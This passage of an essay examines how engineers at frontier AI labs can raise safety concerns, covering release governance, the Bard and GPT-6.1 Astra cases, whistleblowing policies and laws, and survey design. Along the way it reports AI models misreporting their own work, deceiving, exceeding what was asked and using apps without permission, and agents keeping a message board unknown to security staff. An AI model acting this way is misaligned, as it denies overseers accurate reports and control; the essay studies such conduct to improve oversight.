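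In *It's about power*, David Gray Widder and colleagues (2023) let 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees on five continents name their own ethical concerns, which ranged from simple bugs to whether an entire industry should exist. Even fairly powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns. Employers' incentives held some back, and personal circumstances, such as money or a visa that depended on the job, held back others. Widder and colleagues concluded that helping engineers recognize problems is not enough, because they also need power, including collective power, to act.

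The six false reports are near the small end of that range. The engineer could describe a specific fault and propose a specific remedy, such as a check that compares each report with the logs. A lab might readily deal with this but ignore an engineer who thinks it should not build coding models at all. Executives could then easily believe that they listen to staff, while employees with larger objections believe that they don't.

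### Who can block a release

Engineers can fix faults in a model, but they don't decide whether to release it. At OpenAI, the company's leadership makes that decision with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. According to OpenAI, the group bases its advice on separate reports about a model's capabilities and safeguards. The board's Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024, oversees major releases. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns.

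These rules come from the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* and documents from around the same time. OpenAI (2026) still called that framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, before the company began to rewrite it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its 2025 versions, left the decision whether to go ahead with a model to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose board members. Anthropic has since rewritten much of the policy, so these arrangements may have changed.

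Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reached a dangerous level of capability could go on general release only after a corporate governance body had accepted its safety case, a structured argument that the risk was low enough. The framework listed several bodies that could make this decision, including the company's AGI Safety Council.

None of the three frameworks let an individual engineer hold up a release. They differed in how many senior people had to agree. At OpenAI, the chief executive alone can ignore the advisers, subject to the board, whereas Anthropic's policy required a second officer to agree. That requirement is a safeguard only if the second officer can disagree with the chief executive without losing their job.

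How early people with these powers get involved also matters to the engineer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that labs should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would involve senior reviewers months before the release, when a finding like the six false reports would disrupt fewer people's plans.

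### Google's Bard

Google's release of its Bard chatbot in March 2023 is an early example of leaders going ahead despite internal objections. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT less than four months earlier, and Google had no comparable product on the market.

Many employees tried Bard before its release. Bloomberg reported that one of them posted an internal message in February calling it "worse than useless" and asking Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. Testers said that the chatbot's advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash, and that its answers about scuba diving could get someone killed.

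Objections from two employees whose job was to review AI products carried more formal weight. According to The New York Times, they recommended against the launch, and their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. But Gennai said that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether to proceed, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the list. She then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch.

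In both accounts, a manager changed the document before it reached the people who decided. She suppressed part of a safety concern if the Times was right, but if Gennai was right, she separated evidence from a decision that belonged to others, as many companies expect in a review. Either way, the leaders could have read a thorough list of risks without learning that the people who compiled it wanted to stop the launch.

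The objections may still have had some effect. Google told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of such debates, and it added disclaimers and further safeguards. But an employee who had read the February message saw only that thousands of colleagues had also read it and the launch went ahead a few weeks later. That employee could reasonably have concluded that objecting was pointless. Google could have given staff more reason to object by telling them which safeguards their complaints had produced.

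### OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and would go beyond what people had asked without checking back for directions.

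The model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The company's published explanation does not identify the employees who raised the concern or specify whether Jain, the chief executive or the board committee made the final decision. Deception was not a tracked category in the April 2025 framework either, so strictly applying it might not have stopped the release. Someone had to be willing to treat deception as a reason to stop the release anyway, as OpenAI had promised to do after the GPT-4o update.

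Stopping the release had significant drawbacks for OpenAI. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that the company had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, wrote that the announcement came a day before DevDay, OpenAI's event for developers, and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

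But cancelling the launch probably cost OpenAI less than stopping Bard would have cost Google. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two related models the week before, so customers already had recent models to use. It also planned to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it postponed the income from that work rather than giving it up. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI would cancel a launch over deceptive behavior, but weaker evidence about what it would do if a rival were far ahead and OpenAI had nothing else to sell.

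Engineers at OpenAI could learn from this that a failed alignment test can stop a launch at the last minute, which should encourage anyone who has found a model misreporting its own work. But they could not tell what counted as failing, whether a model that gave false reports in 1.5% of runs would fail, or how the company would treat a tester who had only a hunch. Around the start of October, they also saw the company fire three safety researchers, for reasons that are disputed. An engineer might conclude from these events that OpenAI takes bad test results seriously but that discussing them with outsiders is still risky.

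### The case for deciding at the top

There are good arguments for leaving the decision to a few senior people. The engineer with the six logs may not know that another team has already built a filter for false reports, or that the model now on sale makes them twice as often. Executives can find out both facts. They also answer to the board, the courts and customers for the result. Someone who can veto a release but isn't responsible for the delay has little reason to use the veto sparingly.

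Giving many people a veto would also stop a lot of sound releases. Suppose ten safety reviewers each have a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model. If any one of them can block it, the lab will block 40% of its safe models. With 50 reviewers, the figure is 92%. (These numbers are invented, and so are the others in this argument.)

The lab could instead require two objections to block a release. The ten reviewers would then block only about 9% of safe models. If each had a 50% chance of recognizing a dangerous model, at least two would object to it 99% of the time. This assumes that the reviewers judge independently, which people who work together and discuss the model rarely do. Still, a lab has many options between letting one person decide and giving everyone a veto.

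The claim that leaders see all the evidence is the weakest part of the defense. If a finding has to pass through four people, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on accurately, it reaches the top intact only 41% of the time. In the Bard case, what leaders knew of the reviewers' views depended on how one director edited them. In July 2026, OpenAI's security leaders did not know about the agents' message board, although other staff had found it weeks earlier. Central decision-making worked better with GPT-6.1 Astra, perhaps because poor test scores are harder to soften than a tester's opinion. The GPT-4o update was a different kind of failure because the decision-makers knew about the testers' doubts but gave them too little weight.

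Responsibility doesn't reliably make leaders cautious either, because they also gain when a launch succeeds. Jackson praised OpenAI for shelving the model but argued that no private company should make such decisions alone, because a competitor may exploit the delay. He wanted governments to assess models and decide whether companies could release them. That would reduce the commercial pressure on the final decision but wouldn't solve the problem of the missing evidence, because government assessors would also rely on what engineers had recorded and managers had passed on.

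Concentrating responsibility can also make everyone else feel less responsible. When Milgram's volunteers hesitated and asked who was responsible, the experimenter said that he was, and many continued. An engineer may feel the same relief after telling the team lead about the six runs. If the decision belongs to the chief executive, the problem seems to as well, even if the chief executive never hears about it.

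A lab could leave the decision with its executives and still stop managers from rewriting the evidence. The release report could include the engineer's own two-line description of the false reports next to the team lead's summary, and the executive who approved the release could write down why the finding did not prevent it. Engineers would also need to check how their findings were reported. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets employees request a summary of the test results. If the summary mentioned only "occasional inaccuracies", the engineer would know that someone had changed the finding, and would need a way to correct it without going through that person.

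## Reporting channels and legal protection

An engineer who finds that the team lead has changed "false reports" to "occasional inaccuracies" can take the six logs to someone else. Researchers would call this whistleblowing if the lab's handling of the logs counts as wrongdoing. They usually define the term as a current or former member of an organization disclosing illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control, to someone who may be able to act. This definition includes reports made inside the company and practices that break no law, but legal protection is much narrower.

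### Six routes for the six logs

The table shows an engineer's options at OpenAI, which has published the most detailed policy of any frontier lab. OpenAI last revised the policy in January (OpenAI, 2026).

| Route | Who learns the engineer's name | Who should answer | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The manager, and anyone the manager tells | The manager, with no deadline | The engineer can go to the Compliance team |
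| Safety team | The reviewers, and probably the team behind the model | The reviewers, with no deadline | The engineer can go to the Compliance team |
| Anonymous line | Nobody, unless the details give the engineer away | Compliance, once its review ends | The policy describes no appeal |
| Board committee | Whoever sees the name in what Compliance passes on | Compliance, since the policy gives staff no direct path to the committee | The engineer can go to a regulator |
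| Regulator | Officials, unless the report is anonymous | In the EU, the authority, usually within three months; in California, nobody by a fixed date | In the EU, the law may then protect going public |
| Press | The journalist | Nobody | The engineer may have broken a confidentiality agreement for nothing |

OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns through normal business channels first, because judging such concerns takes a lot of context. This is reasonable, since a compliance officer would probably struggle to interpret technical logs. But engineers who follow this policy first raise their concerns with the people who most want a release to go ahead.

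The anonymous line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024, lets Compliance exchange messages with someone whose name it doesn't know. The company says it can't use the line's metadata to identify anyone. But if only one engineer has seen the six runs, the contents of a report about them could still reveal who sent it. Such a report would be much harder to trace if the lab stored its test logs where 50 people could read them.

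When Compliance receives a safety concern, it asks experts whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. It can then pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the right people have already dealt with it. OpenAI doesn't consider this a formal investigation. The procedure works quite well for the engineer's complaint, which is that the decision-makers read a softened summary and never saw the logs. It would help much less if someone disagreed with a fully informed decision.

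Slow responses are a bigger problem. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and send an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, it promises only to tell the reporter when the review has ended. Even 30 days would be too slow for a release three weeks away.

OpenAI's staff may also go to an outside authority without telling the company. The policy's examples include regulators, law enforcement agencies and Congress, but not journalists or independent evaluators. It also lists media leaks and using unapproved communication channels as possible misconduct. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, relayed reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the outside safety organization Redwood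 Research. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

Staff at other labs face similar limits. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported in November 2026 that researchers at Google DeepMind were asking for release from nondisclosure agreements.

### What other labs have published

In December 2025, Anthropic became the second frontier lab to publish a reporting policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report problems at AI companies, called the policy partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (*Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy*, 2025). The table combines the reporting policy with the reporting rules in the 2025 versions of the scaling policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten.

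| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that its technology could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the scaling policy |
| Anonymity | A line that allows anonymous messages in both directions | Anonymous reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Retaliation | Prohibited, including subtle forms such as isolating someone | Prohibited |
| Feedback | Deadlines for misconduct, but not for safety concerns | An investigation, with no deadline for a reply in the scaling policy |

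The difference in scope matters most to the engineer. OpenAI's examples of safety concerns include a model "producing unsafe, biased, or misleading outputs that could cause harm", which fits the six false reports well. Those reports probably don't breach Anthropic's scaling policy, which deals with catastrophic risks. Anthropic may still have a suitable channel. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), the company's public account of its voluntary commitments lists three ways to report AI safety concerns, with confidentiality protections. But outsiders can't check the detailed rules for concerns outside the scaling policy.

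Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies on raising concerns by late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Their public statements are mostly general promises not to retaliate. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a Dutch comparison of more than 70 companies' reporting systems that ranked Google in the bottom three.

AIWI had reviewed OpenAI's earlier three-page policy and made 13 recommendations. It found that the 2026 version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. It praised the new deadlines, although they appear only in the section on misconduct. It noted that OpenAI does not explain how independent Compliance is from executives, or whether staff could enforce the promise of non-retaliation in court.

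OpenAI's reporting policy provides the guarantees that its Preparedness Framework lacks, so the framework's 25% score for speak-up culture seems a little harsh. But written guarantees are only a start, and none of the six companies that AIWI rated publishes how many reports it receives, what it does about them, or how many of the people who made them still work there.

### Do internal channels reduce harm?

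The best field evidence comes from companies' own reporting systems. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. In a 2018 article on earlier results, Welch and Stubben reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% less paid in settlements.

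A lab with an empty inbox therefore shouldn't assume that it is safe. Suppose two labs each have 100 real faults in a year. Staff at one report 60 of them and staff at the other report five. The second lab has the quieter reporting line, but it has 95 faults that nobody has reported. (These numbers are invented.)

The study can't establish that the reports prevented lawsuits. A well-run company may both earn its staff's trust in the reporting line and give people fewer reasons to sue. Fines and lawsuits are also a poor measure of harm from AI, because a new kind of model behavior may hurt many people before any court or regulator decides who is responsible.

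AIWI also cites an EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies. Of the companies that had lost money through misconduct, a third uncovered over 80% of the losses through their reporting channels. This evidence is weaker because EQS sells reporting software and the companies estimated the losses themselves.

### Who reports, and who suffers for it

People often don't report problems even when they say they would. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to people's intention to report than to actual reporting.

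One likely reason is that answering a questionnaire has no consequences. Someone who values honesty can easily tick "I would report this", but an engineer deciding whether to actually report has to consider a mortgage and $2 million in unvested shares. These questionnaires also measure values and intention at the same time, so a respondent who wants to look principled will score high on both.

Part of the gap could be statistical. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.40 with people's willingness to report, and only the most willing 10% do. The trait's correlation with actual reporting would be only about 0.23, even though the trait is just as important, because a yes-or-no outcome hides most of the differences in willingness.

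Kish-Gephart and colleagues found the opposite pattern for several predictors of unethical choice. The two results may be compatible, because people can behave unethically on impulse, but reporting usually takes a deliberate decision, an available channel and some courage. If so, a lab could learn more from what happened to past reports than from asking staff what they intend to do.

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran also concluded that features of the workplace might be the best predictors of retaliation. If so, a good reputation and a polite tone may not be enough to protect an engineer who reports a concern. It would also be harder for a lab to explain retaliation by saying that the people who complain are difficult.

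Newer reviews still don't establish how well intentions to report wrongdoing predict actual reporting. Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues reviewed 217 studies of intentions to report, with 289,458 participants, in *Snitches get Stitches and End up in Ditches*. More than half of the studies used hypothetical scenarios, and only 30 (14%) asked about past events. The findings conflicted even on basic questions such as gender differences. Five studies found that women were more likely to report wrongdoing, while seven found that men had stronger intentions to do so.

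There is less research on what happens after someone reports. In *What Happens After Whistleblowing?*, Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues (2025) found only 34 studies that met their criteria, 20 of which had only American participants. The studies describe dismissal, ostracism, bullying, family distress, anxiety and depression. They may overstate how common these harms are, because an engineer who sends logs to the safety team and is thanked probably won't think of it as whistleblowing, and so may never appear in a study of whistleblowers.

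AIWI's warning about internal channels has a similar problem. It cites research by Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, and others, who found that more than nine in ten corporate retaliation cases under these federal laws involved people who had reported internally. That figure can't show which route is safer, because most people report internally first. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 whistleblowers report inside the company and 90 of them suffer retaliation, while 50 go outside and 10 suffer it. Internal reporters would make up 90% of the cases, but their risk would be about 9%, compared with 20% for the others. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before making a high-stakes report seems sensible whichever route is safer.

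### The law when nothing illegal has happened

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and a lab that releases a model with a 1.5% rate of false reports may not have broken any law. The table roughly summarizes the legal protection the engineer would have in December 2026.

| Law | Status | Would it protect the engineer? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Probably not |
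| California's general whistleblower law | In force | Only if the engineer reasonably suspects lawbreaking |
| New York's general whistleblower law | In force | Possibly, if the engineer works there |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Possibly, if the engineer works in the EU and suspects a breach |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Possibly, and more easily than under SB 53 |

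California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the main American law written for this situation. It protects staff who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

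The engineer would have trouble meeting that threshold. If the model made 15,000 false reports a day and each did $1,000 of damage, the daily total would be $15 million, spread over thousands of separate incidents. The law treats deception as a critical safety incident only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Six false claims about code checks are unlikely to qualify.

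SB 53 also probably doesn't protect an engineer who measures a model's speed, because it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety evaluator who found the same runs would have a stronger claim to protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible.

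SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to people who use it, and report to officers and directors every quarter. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not explicitly provide for the monthly updates or the quarterly reports. The policy lets all staff use the anonymous line, but being allowed to use it does not guarantee them legal protection afterwards.

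If the team lead hid the six runs to mislead a customer or regulator, the engineer could have a much stronger case. California's general law protects all employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law.

The EU's rules cover more kinds of people, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. Since August 2, 2026, the Whistleblower Directive has explicitly applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. Staff can also report directly to an authority, and the European Commission's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports through an online tool since November 2025.

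An engineer in Dublin or Paris would still need to connect the false reports to a breach. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the engineer could argue that leaving out the six runs made the assessment unreliable. It isn't clear that an authority would agree, but the directive requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and within its scope. OpenAI's EU policy similarly covers good-faith reports when it is uncertain whether the law applies. An engineer in San Francisco would probably struggle to use any of this against an American employer.

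The directive also protects some people who go to the press. They generally qualify if they reported the problem through official channels and did not get an appropriate response in time, or if they reasonably believe the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. With a release three weeks away, the engineer would probably have to rely on the second condition, and six runs are weak evidence of imminent danger.

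The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would suit the engineer's situation better. Besides violations of federal law, it would cover failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would protect reports made inside the company as well as those made to the government.

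American courts have applied this phrase before because federal law uses it to protect government employees. In a 2010 case about a former chief of the US Park Police, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. These factors are close to three of Jones's dimensions of moral intensity. The six logs and the error rate would make the engineer's report reasonably specific, but the engineer would also have to explain why misreported code checks might endanger anyone. Evidence that a hospital used the model would help a great deal.

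In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) called the bill the strongest proposal so far. They campaign for such laws, but they are right that the bill would cover dangers well below SB 53's threshold. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, when Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026) reported in early December that Congress was still considering what to include in the defense bill. An engineer deciding what to do that month could not rely on either proposal.

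Even under a good law, retaliation can be hard to prove because employers rarely admit to it. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 reduces this difficulty for the employees it covers. Once they show that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

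### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that nobody could sue a company for ignoring it.

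Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies had since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Several AI labs already have safety teams, so auditors could make the bigger difference. An auditor who reads a release report might ask why six runs are missing, and an engineer might find it easier to answer than to start a complaint. But this depends on whether the auditor can see the raw logs and talk to staff without a manager present.

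OpenAI fired the three safety researchers within days of signing the accord, and one of them had been a contact for an outside evaluator. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two other advocates (2026) took the firings as proof that self-policing doesn't work. The firings don't prove that, because the reasons for them are disputed. Still, an engineer at OpenAI could easily conclude that being frank with an auditor is risky. SB 53 wouldn't remove that risk, because it doesn't name outside auditors as recipients of protected reports. The companies could reduce it by putting in writing what staff may tell an auditor and promising not to ask the auditor who said what.

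Accounting provides a useful precedent. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made a committee of independent directors, instead of the executives, responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor. The committee must also give employees a way to complain confidentially and anonymously about questionable accounting. An AI lab could adopt both rules without waiting for a new law.

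### Trust and formal protection

Some people argue that reporting channels work only if the ethical climate makes staff trust them. AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders at frontier companies support this view. Many did not know about or understand their company's reporting system, and some suspected that it was a trap. One former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on how to report. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and worried staff were probably more likely to take part. If the account of the training is true, the company could easily avoid singling out possible reporters by requiring all staff to take it.

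Evidence from Norway also seems to support the importance of climate. A study that Edirisinghe and colleagues reviewed found that three out of four Norwegian municipal workers report serious misconduct. It attributed the relatively mild consequences of reporting to Norwegian managers and employees being less distant from each other. But Norway also has strong legal protection for workers, so the comparison can't separate the effects of climate from those of law.

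There is better evidence that formal protection can change behavior by itself. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that when American states made unemployment benefits more generous, which made losing a job less costly, employees made more complaints about workplace safety to the federal regulator. The climate of thousands of workplaces is unlikely to have improved at the same time. However, unemployment benefits would do little for an engineer with $2 million in unvested shares, who would need a law or contract that protected the shares too.

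Trust is not enough either. House Democrats, citing The New York Times, wrote in a letter described by Constantin that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. The employees were willing to speak and reached people with the power to act, so more trust would not have changed the outcome.

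A formal channel might have made the warning harder for executives to set aside by requiring someone to record it, answer it in writing and show it to the board. The record would also have been useful later, when the lawmakers complained that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter didn't mention the warnings.

Reporting channels can work even in a poor ethical climate, because formal protection can help people who already want to speak and formal duties can force managers to respond. Whether protection also changes the climate probably depends on what colleagues see when someone uses it. If reporting policies are like codes of conduct, which seem to matter mainly when employers enforce them, a lab's first few cases will affect trust more than the wording of the policy. A lab that wanted engineers to use its anonymous reporting line could publish how many concerns it received each quarter,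 how long it took to answer them, and how often it delayed a release that someone had raised concerns about.

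## How climate inside an AI lab could be measured

No frontier lab seems to have published a survey asking its staff whether they speak up about concerns, and nobody seems to have published results from the Ethical Climate Questionnaire at a frontier lab. If labs published how many concerns they received and how quickly they answered them, outsiders would have some of the first useful figures on whether staff speak up.

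### Existing surveys

The closest attempt to measure this climate is a survey by AIWI, open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers which concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels people use. The core survey takes five minutes, with an optional ten-minute extension. Coventry University's ethics board approved it. AIWI screens out impostors with trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. It plans to publish a report, but no results seem to be public as of early December 2026.

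Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported on a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

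The 82% may sound worse than it is, because it includes anyone who kept quiet even once. If each worker had 16 concerns and a 10% chance of withholding each one, 81% would have kept quiet at least once and 49% more than once, which is close to what the survey found. The result is compatible with workers raising nine out of ten concerns. A better survey would measure how many concerns people had and how many they raised. It would also separate safety concerns from accuracy concerns, since an engineer who lets an exaggerated sales demo pass may still report a dangerous model.

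Larger surveys of AI developers tend not to measure ethical climate. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries about their knowledge of AI ethics and how they apply it. Software testers were less familiar with most ethical principles than people in oversight roles, which might make them slower to recognize a safety issue. But the researchers recruited through online forums and a paid panel, where they offered about $12.58 an hour, a rate that would attract few engineers at frontier labs. The follow-up survey that the University of Manchester has announced will also cover a broad population of engineers.

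AI labs already survey their own staff about AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI's framework provides for asking employees to predict capability gains and benchmark results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to judge whether its Opus 4.6 model could do the work of entry-level researchers. A company that accepts staff opinions as evidence about a model would have little basis, in principle, for objecting to a survey on whether staff feel able to criticize the company. The results would fit well in a risk report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already includes a review of its misalignment assessment, written by the company's own model, Claude.

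### How the available evidence can mislead

Without good surveys, most of what outsiders know comes from people who have left, people who won't give their names, and the companies.

People who leave can speak more freely than those who stay, but they often leave because something went wrong. AIWI examined six cases of named whistleblowers and found that they had tried internal channels first. Employees whose managers promptly fixed the problem would not be among such cases, so the cases can't show how often internal channels fail.

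Even after OpenAI fired them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the week of the firings. Such a sharp contrast helps their argument, but it would be easy to test if OpenAI had asked its staff the same five questions every month, because the answers from September and October would show whether anything changed.

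Agreement from staff who stayed is a useful check on the account of someone who left. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, pointed out that key staff still at Anthropic had publicly endorsed Coxon's view, which had not happened with earlier resignations. This endorsement makes it less likely that Coxon was merely disappointed with his employer.

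Anonymous informants, such as those who spoke to Mills, have less to lose, but readers can't tell how typical they are. For a report that the US State Department commissioned, the company Gladstone AI spoke with more than 200 experts, including staff at four leading labs. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes the worries of several of these staff. Gladstone didn't name them or their employers, so readers can't tell whether two accounts came from different labs or from close colleagues at one. One Gladstone author called the project a "de-facto clearing house for the concerns of frontier researchers", so contented researchers had less reason to get in touch. Some informants also feared that they would lose their influence over later decisions if they went public, and a question about fear of dismissal would miss that reason for staying silent.

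Surveys that rely on volunteers can underestimate or overestimate a problem. Imagine a lab with 1,000 employees, 300 of whom (30%) are afraid to raise concerns. If 20% of the fearful staff and 50% of the others answer a company survey, only 15% of the replies will come from fearful people. If a campaign group runs the survey and the response rates are reversed, 52% will. Researchers should therefore publish each team's response rate and treat an unusually low one as a possible warning sign.

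Companies' descriptions of themselves mostly cover what they intend. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* says employees can raise concerns "without fear of retaliation", but only the employees know whether they are afraid. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI linked to a public whistleblowing policy, xAI said its policy was private because it applied only to xAI employees, and the Chinese lab Zhipu AI preferred not to answer. Yet *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave xAI's framework 75% for speak-up culture because it clearly states whistleblower protections, although it gives few details. A rating based on one document can easily reward a company just for including the right statement.

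Concerns that nobody voiced are the hardest to study because they leave no complaint, email or resignation letter. A lab could look for them by taking a random sample of old test logs, identifying the faults in them, and checking whether anyone had opened those logs and reported the faults. This would detect cases where an engineer saw false reports in a log and told no one, but not cases where a tester had only a vague feeling that a model was slightly off.

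### A survey with randomized cases

A better study would measure the climate, test what changes people's decisions, and then check what they do. Suppose 400 people in 40 teams of ten take part. They fill in the Ethical Climate Questionnaire and answer questions about any concerns they had in the past six months and how those concerns were handled.

Each person then reads a vignette, a short invented case, about an engineer who finds six false reports three weeks before a release. The researchers vary three details at random:

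- **Reward:** the lab gives credit in performance reviews for finding faults, or only for launching on time.
- **Peer opinion:** two colleagues think the safety team should see the logs, or they think the runs are noise.
- **The superior's view:** the team lead has asked to hear about anomalies, or has said that she wants no more surprises before the launch.

This makes eight versions, each read by 50 people. Participants choose whether to send the logs today, wait for another test, or leave the runs out of the write-up. Those who choose to wait should also say until when, and what they would do then.

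Random assignment avoids the problem that honest people may have chosen honest teams. Each participant reads about a team lead chosen at random, so a difference between the groups must come from the vignette or from chance. If each team's members are divided evenly between the two versions of a detail, comparing 200 people with 200 others gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The margin for an interaction, such as whether rewards matter more under an unreceptive team lead, would be about 18 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many people, which helps explain why so few studies have convincingly tested Treviño's model.

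The vignettes can show what influences a decision, but they don't reliably show how many people would speak up. In the Dutch experiment on obedience, far more students predicted they would report the unethical study than actually reported it. The researchers would therefore follow the 40 teams for six months and count the concerns they raised, how long each waited for an answer, and whether the answer addressed the evidence. Teams that scored well on the questionnaire should raise a larger share of their concerns. If they don't, the questionnaire may be measuring something else, such as how much people like their colleagues.

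Labs could publish much of this without an outside study. According to AIWI, companies in several other industries already regularly publish evaluations of how well their whistleblowing systems work and protect people.

### More problems or more trust

A lab would have trouble interpreting a count of the concerns its staff raise. If the count rose from 20 in one quarter to 40 in the next, the models might have become worse, or staff might have become more willing to report faults they used to ignore, which would be a good sign.

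The total number of concerns can also rise for administrative reasons. In early 2026, Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting breaches of its scaling policy and let employees make informal inquiries about possible breaches. If the lab counts each inquiry, its total could rise even if neither the models nor the staff had changed. To account for this, it would have to count each channel separately and include concerns that people post in a work chat.

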